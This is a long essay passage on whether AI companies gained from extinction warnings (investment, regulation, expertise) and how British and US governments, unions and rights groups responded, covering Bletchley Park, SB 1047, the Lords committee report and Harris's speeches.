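As Swoboda and colleagues argued, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in AI investment than extinction warnings are. Comparing companies does little to show whether the warnings attracted money. OpenAI warned of extinction and received $13 billion from Microsoft, far more than Cohere raised, but it also had the most famous AI product in the world.

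Cohere at least shows that a company could attract investors while mocking the warnings. Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia had recently backed Cohere when Gomez gave his June interview. In a letter to staff that November, which BNN Bloomberg (2023) obtained, he assured them that "fantastic stories" about killer machines and the end of the world had not diverted the company from its work. In the same letter he criticised rivals for accepting money from cloud companies on terms that required them to spend it with those companies. Gomez evidently thought that dismissing talk of doomsday was good for Cohere's image.

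OpenAI was also less open about danger than a company using it as an advertisement might be. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning officials about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that the company wanted to restrict talk of harm, whether present or future. But a company could advertise danger and still restrict what its staff say, because it may like vague talk about a powerful future machine and dislike an employee's report about a fault in a product it already sells.

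Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening people is a risky business strategy, because worried voters and officials may demand immediate regulation. By 2026 the industry had a serious problem with public opinion. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate power, told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". In the midterm elections that November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Electricity bills and noise could explain those votes without any fear of extinction, so the results show only that alarm about AI can hurt the companies.

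The investment argument therefore remains a plausible guess. Testing it properly would require examining companies' pitches to investors, or comparing companies that had similar products but talked about danger differently.

### Whether companies wanted the rules they asked for

The best evidence that companies sought favourable rules comes from May 2023. On 16 May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. He proposed that developers be required to meet licensing and testing requirements before releasing a model, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

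GeekWire reported that Altman wanted Congress to focus oversight on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. This would have spared most start-ups, but it could still have protected OpenAI from any newcomer that grew large enough to compete with it.

In Europe, OpenAI was asking for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which places strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company objected to an amendment that would have classed systems as high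 risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting job descriptions.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved alone. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had sent the paper at policymakers' request and still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

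These documents show that OpenAI's public and private positions differed, but they do little to show that extinction talk helped it. OpenAI first met Commission officials about the Act in June 2022, almost a year before the extinction statement. Its paper relied on the usefulness of its systems and the precautions it was already taking. Still, OpenAI could, without contradicting itself, tell Brussels that its existing models did not need the strictest rules and tell Washington that more powerful ones would need licences. Critics had said that companies would benefit from this division between present and future systems.

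The companies had a chance to support such a law in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, addressed future catastrophes and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they broke the rules and caused a disaster. If the companies had warned of extinction to get rules about distant dangers, this bill was close to what they should have wanted.

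OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should write such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments. After legislators made some of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he was concerned about the burden on California's AI companies and thought the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous.

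SB 1047 would have imposed legal liability on the companies, and a critic could reply that they wanted a licence that kept competitors out instead. But OpenAI was not pressing for a licence when Altman next testified to the Senate, in May 2025. At that hearing, which was about beating China, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that companies and politicians use this kind of language to justify removing safety rules. Fear of a rival country served that purpose better than fear of extinction, because fear of extinction gives governments a reason to regulate.

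Another possible reply is that a company can earn trust by calling for regulation in general and lose nothing by fighting each actual bill. This describes OpenAI's conduct from 2022 to 2025 fairly well. But it changes the claim, because the company would then gain from the absence of rules. If support for a bill and opposition to it both count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could count against the claim.

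Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and advocacy groups in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The possibility of companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and one of those experts thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. People who want AI development restrained view the industry similarly. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint, partly because the people who rise to lead them tend to believe strongly in AI's benefits.

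By 2025 the companies' disagreement had become a fight between political funds. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. Sledge reported that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the non-profit not spend the money on elections.

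The two networks spent most heavily on a Democratic primary in New York. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Across the campaign, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

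Anthropic fits the claim about favourable rules better than OpenAI does, because it has repeatedly backed, sometimes with money, regulation that its own warnings would justify. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to bear the same cost. But Anthropic's conduct is just as consistent with believing its own warnings, and it supported SB 1047 only after the bill was amended.

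The claim gained some strength in the summer of 2026. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had published plans for regulating the most powerful models, with independent testing before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers. But the plans came after AI systems had caused real security problems, so the executives no longer needed to invoke extinction to argue for regulation. By August, the Trump administration was preparing only a voluntary review process.

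AI companies asked for rules that could have protected them, but most opposed the legislative proposal closest to those rules. Nobody has shown that extinction talk led to a law that favoured them.

### How executives became the accepted experts

Altman's 2023 testimony had a clearer effect on whom policymakers listened to. At the hearing, senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal agency to license AI. The law firm Pillsbury observed that their positions echoed Altman's. Executives also had places at Britain's AI summit that November.

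Senators heard from an academic as well as executives, and about more immediate harms as well as distant dangers. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, the other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by talking about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality.

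Wei and colleagues found broader evidence of influence. In 15 of their 17 interviews, experts said that industry was helping to set the agenda by steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85 percent of them. But the experts mostly described companies promoting arguments against regulation, and an extinction warning is not an argument against regulation.

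Executives could get policymakers' attention without warning of extinction, because they ran the companies that built the technology. When Altman returned to the Senate in 2025 to discuss competition with China, the senators were largely friendly and deferential. In July 2026 Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were also trying to shape American policy through public statements, and both presented concentrated control of AI as the greater danger.

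Of the three possible gains, the best supported is that executives became accepted experts. Extinction talk probably helped in 2023, when it gave Altman and the other signatories a reason to advise governments on restraining their own industry. They kept that standing when they later argued for rapid AI development, which suggests that their standing depended more on ChatGPT's success and the companies' wealth than on the warning.

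## Britain: a government that adopted the warning and was criticised for it

On 26 October 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech and said that when so many of the biggest AI developers warned of such risks, leaders had a responsibility to take them seriously. A week later he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By then a professional body for computing had denied that AI threatened humanity, and unions and rights groups had accused the government of letting technology companies set its agenda.

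### How a growth project became a safety project

Before adopting the extinction warning, Sunak's government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. Under its March 2023 policy paper, they would follow five principles not backed by new law. In April it promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, adaptable models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers wanted the taskforce to build Britain's own capability in these models and help businesses and public services use them. Ministers did not mention extinction, but they did promise to make the models safe and reliable, largely so that people would trust them enough to use them.

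The extinction statement came out on 30 May, and Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) traces how the government's focus moved towards safety over the following months. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead the taskforce. In September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 under a later name. The institute had a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. The science and technology department kept the taskforce's original work on public services and national capability.

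The government also disbanded two groups of outside advisers with a broader remit, the AI Council in July and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that the government needed to be more agile and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

This is some evidence that extinction warnings can change an institution's priorities, as the critics feared, but it only partly supports their claim that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. Inside the taskforce, safety displaced plans to spread the use of AI, and the taskforce had never been set up to work on discrimination. Closing the two advisory groups is closer to what the critics had in mind. The government kept a £400,000 competition for ways to make AI fairer, and its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that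 the government's work was still balanced despite the change in rhetoric. The taskforce had 250 times as much money as the competition, although testing the largest models also costs far more than awarding prizes.

### Sunak's warning and his reassurances

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) started with more familiar dangers. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and terrorists and criminals could use it for attacks, fraud, disinformation or child sexual abuse. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and read out the extinction statement. Immediately afterwards he told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He thought the government should act anyway because the consequences would be so serious, which is close to the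 argument Price and Connelly made against *Nature*.

Sunak proposed modest action. The new institute would test AI models, since companies should not be "marking their own homework", and an international panel of experts would report on the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. Britain would not "rush to regulate", and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also announced £100 million to speed up the use of AI in treating previously incurable diseases, and promoted Britain as a place for AI companies to grow.

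Sunak presented AI as a threat to humanity, repeating the extinction warning as a reason for a summit and a new institute. In securitization theory's terms, he accepted the threat but took no exceptional measures. Critics had worried that politicians would pass laws about future AI and neglect the AI already in use, but Sunak declined to pass new laws about either.

He also promised that the institute would study the full range of risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, but his successors later narrowed that range.

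### Three British objections

Only one of the three main objections denied the danger outright. It came in an open letter from BCS, the professional body once called the British Computer Society, which began collecting signatures on the day Sunak announced the summit. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reported in July that more than 1,370 people had signed, most of them based in Britain. They included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and Polly Curtis, head of the think tank Demos.

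The BCS letter says that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" but gives no argument for this. It shares the distraction critique's claim that extinction risk is speculative but omits the rest of the critique, since it accuses no company of anything and describes no harm that AI was already doing. BCS wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI. As a professional body, BCS could gain from such licences, just as OpenAI could gain from licences for powerful models.

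On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak a letter much more hostile to the companies. The TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaign on data and digital rights. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the government to look instead at employers who let an algorithm fire people, lenders who profile customers by identity or postcode, and police who use discredited software to predict crime.

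All four claims of the distraction critique appear in that letter, but exclusion is the main one. Some signatories had been excluded themselves. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, interim chair of the data ethics board until the government disbanded it. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* campaign pointed out that British public bodies were already making automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias.

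The third objection came from people inside the summit. The AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues* is a statement by 12 organisations and individuals from civil society, including Alondra Nelson, who had criticised narrow ideas of AI safety in *Science*, and Deborah Raji, who had criticised the extinction statement. They wrote that the summit's interest in the newest models should not distract from a decade of evidence about existing ones. The three groups wanted different things:

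| Document | View of extinction | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| BCS letter, July | Denied the threat | Professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, well-funded regulation |
| Letter to Sunak, 30 October | Thought it remote and speculative | An equal say for workers and others whom AI already affects |
| Statement by summit participants | Allowed for future risks but took no view on extinction | Enforcement of existing law, mandatory independent testing, legal liability, ways for people to get redress, and penalties |

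The participants' statement is the most useful of the three to a government because it names the powers that regulators would need. It is also the hardest to dismiss as the work of one camp. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, which could sign because the statement does not require anyone to believe that extinction is unlikely. The statement argues that a society without the laws and institutions to handle today's AI will be unprepared for future AI. Brauner and Chan had made a similar case for rules that serve both purposes.

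The signatories used the same image as Sunak, writing that companies must not "mark their own homework". On testing, they disagreed with him mainly about whether it should be compulsory. Sunak wanted the government to test models that companies had agreed to share, while the signatories wanted the law to require testing by people independent of the industry.

### Who was invited to Bletchley Park

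The complaint that the summit left people out is easier to check than most of the critics' claims, because the government published its guest list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 120 organisations and governments:

- 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups
- 40 companies and related organisations
- 27 foreign governments, including China's
- 7 international bodies, such as the United Nations

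The government invited critics to the summit, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects people. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla had both signed the letter calling the summit a closed-door event. The government also invited the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the two warnings.

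However, trade unions were left off the list entirely, even though union federations representing workers in Europe, America and most of the rest of the world supported the letter. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, complained that AI was already influencing who gets hired and fired while working people had no place in the discussions. On this evidence, the critics were right that workers were excluded, but wrong if they meant that nobody represented the critics' own arguments.

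The government gave practical reasons for the short guest list. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, cited the small venue and the need for a focused discussion. He wanted a rough balance between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government. The small venue explains why most groups could not attend, but not why there was room for 40 industry organisations and no union. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

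A guest list also cannot show who had influence. A company that builds the models under discussion may have more influence than several universities, especially when the host depends on it for access. The participants who signed the November statement described their own views as those of "a limited few" and asked governments to include more people, particularly from poorer regions. The guest list included several African governments and the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, but few civil society groups from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

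### Whether the agenda changed

In September, officials chose to focus the summit on two kinds of risk, misuse (such as help with a biological attack) and loss of control. They limited the discussion to "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had objected to that word in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it "an undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models out of regulation.

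The programme was broader than this scope suggests. Three of the first day's four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability and loss of control. The fourth was about bringing frontier AI into society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that topics would include election disruption, the erosion of social trust and global inequality.

The letter of 30 October cannot have prompted that fourth discussion, because the government had published a programme two weeks earlier (*AI Safety Summit programme*, 2023) and UKTN had listed the social topics on 23 October. Earlier criticism may have helped. Ministers and officials consulted civil society groups before the summit, and in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of those meetings the government thanked them for views that "helped shape the conversation". Governments usually thank the people they consult,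 so this is weak evidence that the groups changed the agenda.

Some of the consultation may even have kept wider issues out of the summit. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, took part in a separate roundtable on AI and the public good. According to its note, the government was holding wider discussions because the summit would deal only with frontier safety. Separate discussions like these can let a government show that it has listened to its critics without giving their concerns time in front of foreign ministers.

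The summit ended with much the same priorities. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and also had a substantive discussion of wider effects on society. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to work together on AI's risks. Ministers told the UK Parliament that this was "in the interest of all humanity".

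### The Lords call for a new balance

The critics found more support in Parliament. The House of Lords committee heard 41 expert witnesses and published its report on 2 February 2024. It concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", that existential risk was exaggerated, and that it must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. This is very close to the distraction critique, but the committee does not speak for the government.

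Some of the committee's argument came from the critics. It cites written evidence from Connected by Data, one of the three coordinators of the October letter, when discussing how to stop companies from capturing policy. It also heard from Lawrence, who warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The Open Data Institute, another signatory of the October letter, told the committee that big technology firms had largely shaped the summit's view of risk. The committee also cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in its pages on bias.

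But other witnesses had commercial reasons for wanting less concern about extinction. The committee cites Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders later helped pay for the Leading the Future campaign, and a lawyer at Clifford Chance for the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate dangers. The committee's own main worry was that Britain would fall behind. It asked ministers for "a more positive vision" of the opportunities, and its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing a possible "AI goldrush", as the law firm Burges Salmon reported. The critics and the investors both wanted the government to talk less about extinction, but the unions wanted protection for workers and the investors wanted room for new companies.

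The committee's recommendations reflect both groups. It called for more computing power and support for start-ups, but also for ethicists and social scientists to advise the AI Safety Institute, better methods for detecting discrimination, and a register of AI risks that civil society would help write. It thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies, and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

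The committee also examined possible conflicts of interest. Hogarth and his investment platform had invested in AI businesses, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments and the government's shift towards safety, but asked for more openness about such appointments.

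Its case against existential risk is less careful. The committee thought it "highly likely" that no such danger would materialise within ten years. Phil Blunsom of Cohere told it that he saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, who had signed both 2023 warnings, thought current systems lacked the ability to carry out long-term plans, but could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. Russell's evidence does not give much support to the committee's confidence about the next ten years.

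The committee also admitted that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophes, which it defined as events that kill more than 1,000 people in Britain and cost tens of billions. It did not think such events likely within three years but could not rule them out. Without reliable warning signs for a smaller disaster, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that concern about a larger one is exaggerated.

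The government conceded little. Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, replied in May that it was already "pursuing a balanced strategic approach". She denied that outside experts had compromised its impartiality. She also noted that it had hired researchers with experience at leading AI companies, which a critic worried about industry influence would have seen as part of the problem.

### From safety to security

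Labour won the general election in July 2024, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will have a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

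Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise that the institute would explore social harms such as bias, which were part of its official remit even if security always came first. In late 2023 a senior official had also told the Lords committee that the institute would examine harms to society and work with professional ethicists. Fortune (2025) noted that the institute had looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion.

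Kyle said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through the fairness competition and its work on checking that AI systems are trustworthy. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted whether there was still a plan to address the harms that the AI Security Institute had dropped.

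The government remained concerned about loss of control. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not safely ignore this. He did not mention extinction, and wrote mostly about protecting British citizens and their allies and about democratic countries keeping their lead in AI. The government's focus had moved from a threat to humanity towards a threat to the nation, as Sears's theory of rivalry would predict.

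### How much the critics influenced Britain

Sunak quoted the extinction statement even though critics had been attacking such warnings for months. Their criticism was not the reason he refused to rush into new laws, because that position was already in the policy paper from March. The critics may have helped to get social harms onto the programme and into the institute's first remit. Officials met some of them, and the timing fits, but no official has credited them with either change.

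The unions and rights groups had their greatest influence on the Lords committee, which took evidence from them and repeated their argument that extinction warnings were a distraction. But the committee might have reached much the same conclusion without them, because investors and technology companies were making a similar argument.

The renaming came more than a year after the summit, under a different governing party, and Kyle used none of the critics' arguments to defend it. Other explanations fit better. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* suggests that governments increasingly saw technology as a form of national power, and that in American politics "safety" had become associated with partisan disputes about emotional harm. The British government was also seeking business from AI companies. On the day of the renaming, it announced an agreement with Anthropic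 to explore how the company's AI could improve public services, and said it wanted more such deals. The summit participants had asked for research with "unambiguous independence from industry influence".

In 2025 the institute talked less about humanity's survival, as some critics had wanted, and gave more attention to some present harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, where a criminal uses AI against a victim. This was not what the rights groups and unions had asked for. The October letter had been mostly about employers, lenders and police forces using AI in ways that might be legal, and bias mattered most in these cases.

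## The United States: critics with a place in government policy

In the United States, some of the researchers who responded to the extinction warnings had worked in the White House and helped write its AI policy before either warning appeared, whereas British unions and rights groups had to petition Sunak's government from outside. The American researchers' contact with government is therefore easy to document, but it is harder to tell whether the arguments of 2023 changed anything, because officials already agreed with much of what the critics said.

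### The Blueprint and the FAccT statement

The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under its five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should respect people's privacy. People should also know when a system is helping to make a decision about them, and should be able to reach a human instead. The Blueprint had no legal force. It dealt with matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care, and did not discuss extinction.

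Alondra Nelson was acting director of the office for much of 2022, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian advised the White House on the Blueprint. Nelson left the administration in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. According to VentureBeat, both signed a statement that June from FAccT, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

The FAccT statement is five sentences long. Its signatories say their research had "long anticipated" harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and that this work shows how to design, audit or resist such systems. They ask policymakers to "fully deploy" the tools that already exist. The statement does not mention extinction or accuse anyone of causing a distraction. VentureBeat contrasted it with the two earlier warnings because it focused on current harms.

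The wording was mild enough for people who disagreed about extinction to sign. Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan signed, but so did Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that people may be unable to control superintelligent AI; and Alan Chan, who had volunteered to help with the extinction statement. Nelson, a former official closely associated with the Blueprint, wrote on Twitter that a policy group she belonged to thought urgent attention should go to both neglected present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon."

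### Meetings at the White House

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May 2023, almost four weeks before the extinction statement. The White House (2023) said afterwards that it was imperative to mitigate AI's "current and potential risks". In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) warned that AI could infringe civil rights and privacy and erode faith in democracy.

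Officials also met people other than AI company leaders. On 30 June they heard union leaders' concerns about jobs, health, privacy and civil rights, according to the White House (2023). The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) lists ten organisations whose leaders met Harris on 12 July, including the AFL-CIO (the country's largest federation of unions), AARP (an organisation for older people) and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

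At a roundtable with Vice President Harris, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that attention to generative AI, or to what very powerful models might do one day, could draw the government away from how AI was "already affecting the American people". She also praised the administration for "leading on AI since before it became a headline" (Givens, 2023, *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI*). She was asking it to continue a policy she liked, and thought excitement about chatbots could be as much of a distraction as fear of catastrophe.

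The records of that meeting show why similar wording is weak evidence of influence. Givens called the choice between innovation and protection from harm "a false choice", and Harris used the same phrase. But a White House briefing had already said that Harris would use it, according to a reporter's notes shared with the rest of the press (Gaynor, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*). The briefing also described older people targeted by scams, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers pushed by automated trackers to skip breaks. The official account of the meeting later credited civil society leaders with sharing all three examples. Officials may have collected them from the groups while preparing, or known about them for years.

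Givens also wanted a policy for the federal government's own use of AI, based on the Blueprint. The briefing shows that the White House budget office was already planning draft guidance on this. The draft appeared on 1 November and was close to what she had asked for, but she had not prompted it.

TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023) reported that the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, was pleased that the White House felt the urgency of the moment. But Harris told the same gathering that "we should not dampen or in any way slow down innovation" that can improve people's lives, according to CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI*. That position was hard to reconcile with the pause letter, and it could also be an argument against strict rules on present harms.

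In October, 87 human rights and civil rights organisations wrote to Congress that "the risks posed by AI are not theoretical". Their letter, which Human Rights Watch (2023) published on 17 October, describes hiring tools that create barriers for disabled people, and wrongful arrests, mostly of Black Americans, after false facial recognition matches. The organisations welcomed the presence of some civil society representatives at the Senate's first AI forum in September. They asked Congress to draw on the expertise of the communities AI affects most.

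The letter does not mention extinction, although the phrase "not theoretical" hints at the contrast the critics were drawing. The letter is poor evidence of influence on the White House, because President Biden issued his executive order on AI only 13 days later and officials had been planning action since at least July.

### Harris on the word "existential"

Harris made the administration's fullest reply to the extinction warnings on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened. Speaking at the American embassy in London, she said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity" and "demand global action". She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that, to many people, "also feel existential" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

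She asked whether it was not existential for an older man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his healthcare plan, for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or for a family when a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that disinformation was existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

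Harris accepted that AI could endanger humanity, but she raised other dangers alongside that one. She also described the danger to humanity narrowly. Both her examples were weapons that people might use, and she did not mention an AI system escaping human control, which many signers of the extinction statement feared.

According to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), a White House official explained the speech to reporters by saying that many people in the debate wanted "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and that Harris often asked, "existential to whom?" The official added that policymakers should ask whose interests AI serves and "who has been at the table".

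Meredith Whittaker had made almost the same argument as Harris that spring, when she replied to Geoffrey Hinton that present harms may well be existential for the people who suffer them. Nothing Sunak said came as close to Whittaker's argument. But Whittaker had also denied there was good evidence for the larger danger, while Harris called it profound "without question". Harris thus repeated part of the exclusion claim and rejected the speculation claim. She said that some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing, but did not accuse them of using extinction talk to do it.

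Harris's use of "existential" gives officials a reason to act on both kinds of harm but doesn't help them choose between the two. A man who loses his health insurance may die, and so may everyone in an engineered pandemic, but officials still have to decide how many staff to assign to each problem. She avoided that choice by promising to deal with everything. Newspaper readers may have got a different impression, since one headline listed in the White House's *ICYMI* summary of the coverage was "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

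Harris's announcements also covered both kinds of risk. She launched the US AI Safety Institute to write standards for testing models, and released the draft guidance on how government agencies use AI. She said ten foundations had pledged $200 million "in response to my call". Grunewald counted that pledge among his evidence on funding. If Harris's account is right, the White House deserves some of the credit, and the pledge is weaker evidence of what foundations would have done by themselves.

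### A policy older than the critique

Harris said in London that she and Biden had brought together computer scientists, civil rights activists, business leaders and legal scholars "before generative AI captured global attention", to address deepfakes, privacy violations and discrimination. The dates support her account. The Blueprint came out five months before the pause letter, and in February 2023 Biden signed an order on racial equity that required federal agencies to root out bias in their use of AI.

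The distraction critique cannot have caused either decision, but the people behind it may have contributed, because researchers who studied discrimination had influenced the White House by working there. Their ideas were already official policy before anyone needed to defend them against the extinction warnings.

Between October 2022 and October 2023, the US government added catastrophic risk to its existing programme on AI and civil rights. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results to the government, which the Blueprint had not. The extinction warnings and the arrival of ChatGPT are more likely causes of that addition than the critics are. Britain had no comparable programme on AI and civil rights, and the warnings helped turn its growth project into a safety project.

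Party politics would also have pushed Harris in this direction, because unions and civil rights groups are important allies of the Democratic Party. As California's attorney general, she had worked to protect older people from online scams and prosecuted online harassment of women, so two of the harms she spoke about in 2023 had interested her for years.

That leaves a smaller role for the critique. It may have helped Harris decide to focus her London speech on present harms while her hosts were concentrating on frontier models, and it may have supplied some of her language. Her office knew the critics' arguments, and Givens had asked for this emphasis in July. But the public accounts of the meetings don't show any official dropping or changing a plan because of what a visitor said.

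### Risk and threat in 25 American texts

The study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells helps explain why the Biden administration could combine these concerns so easily. They tagged passages in their 25 texts using 30 codes, most of them from securitization theory and the rest added after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

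The pairs of codes are more informative than the totals:

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
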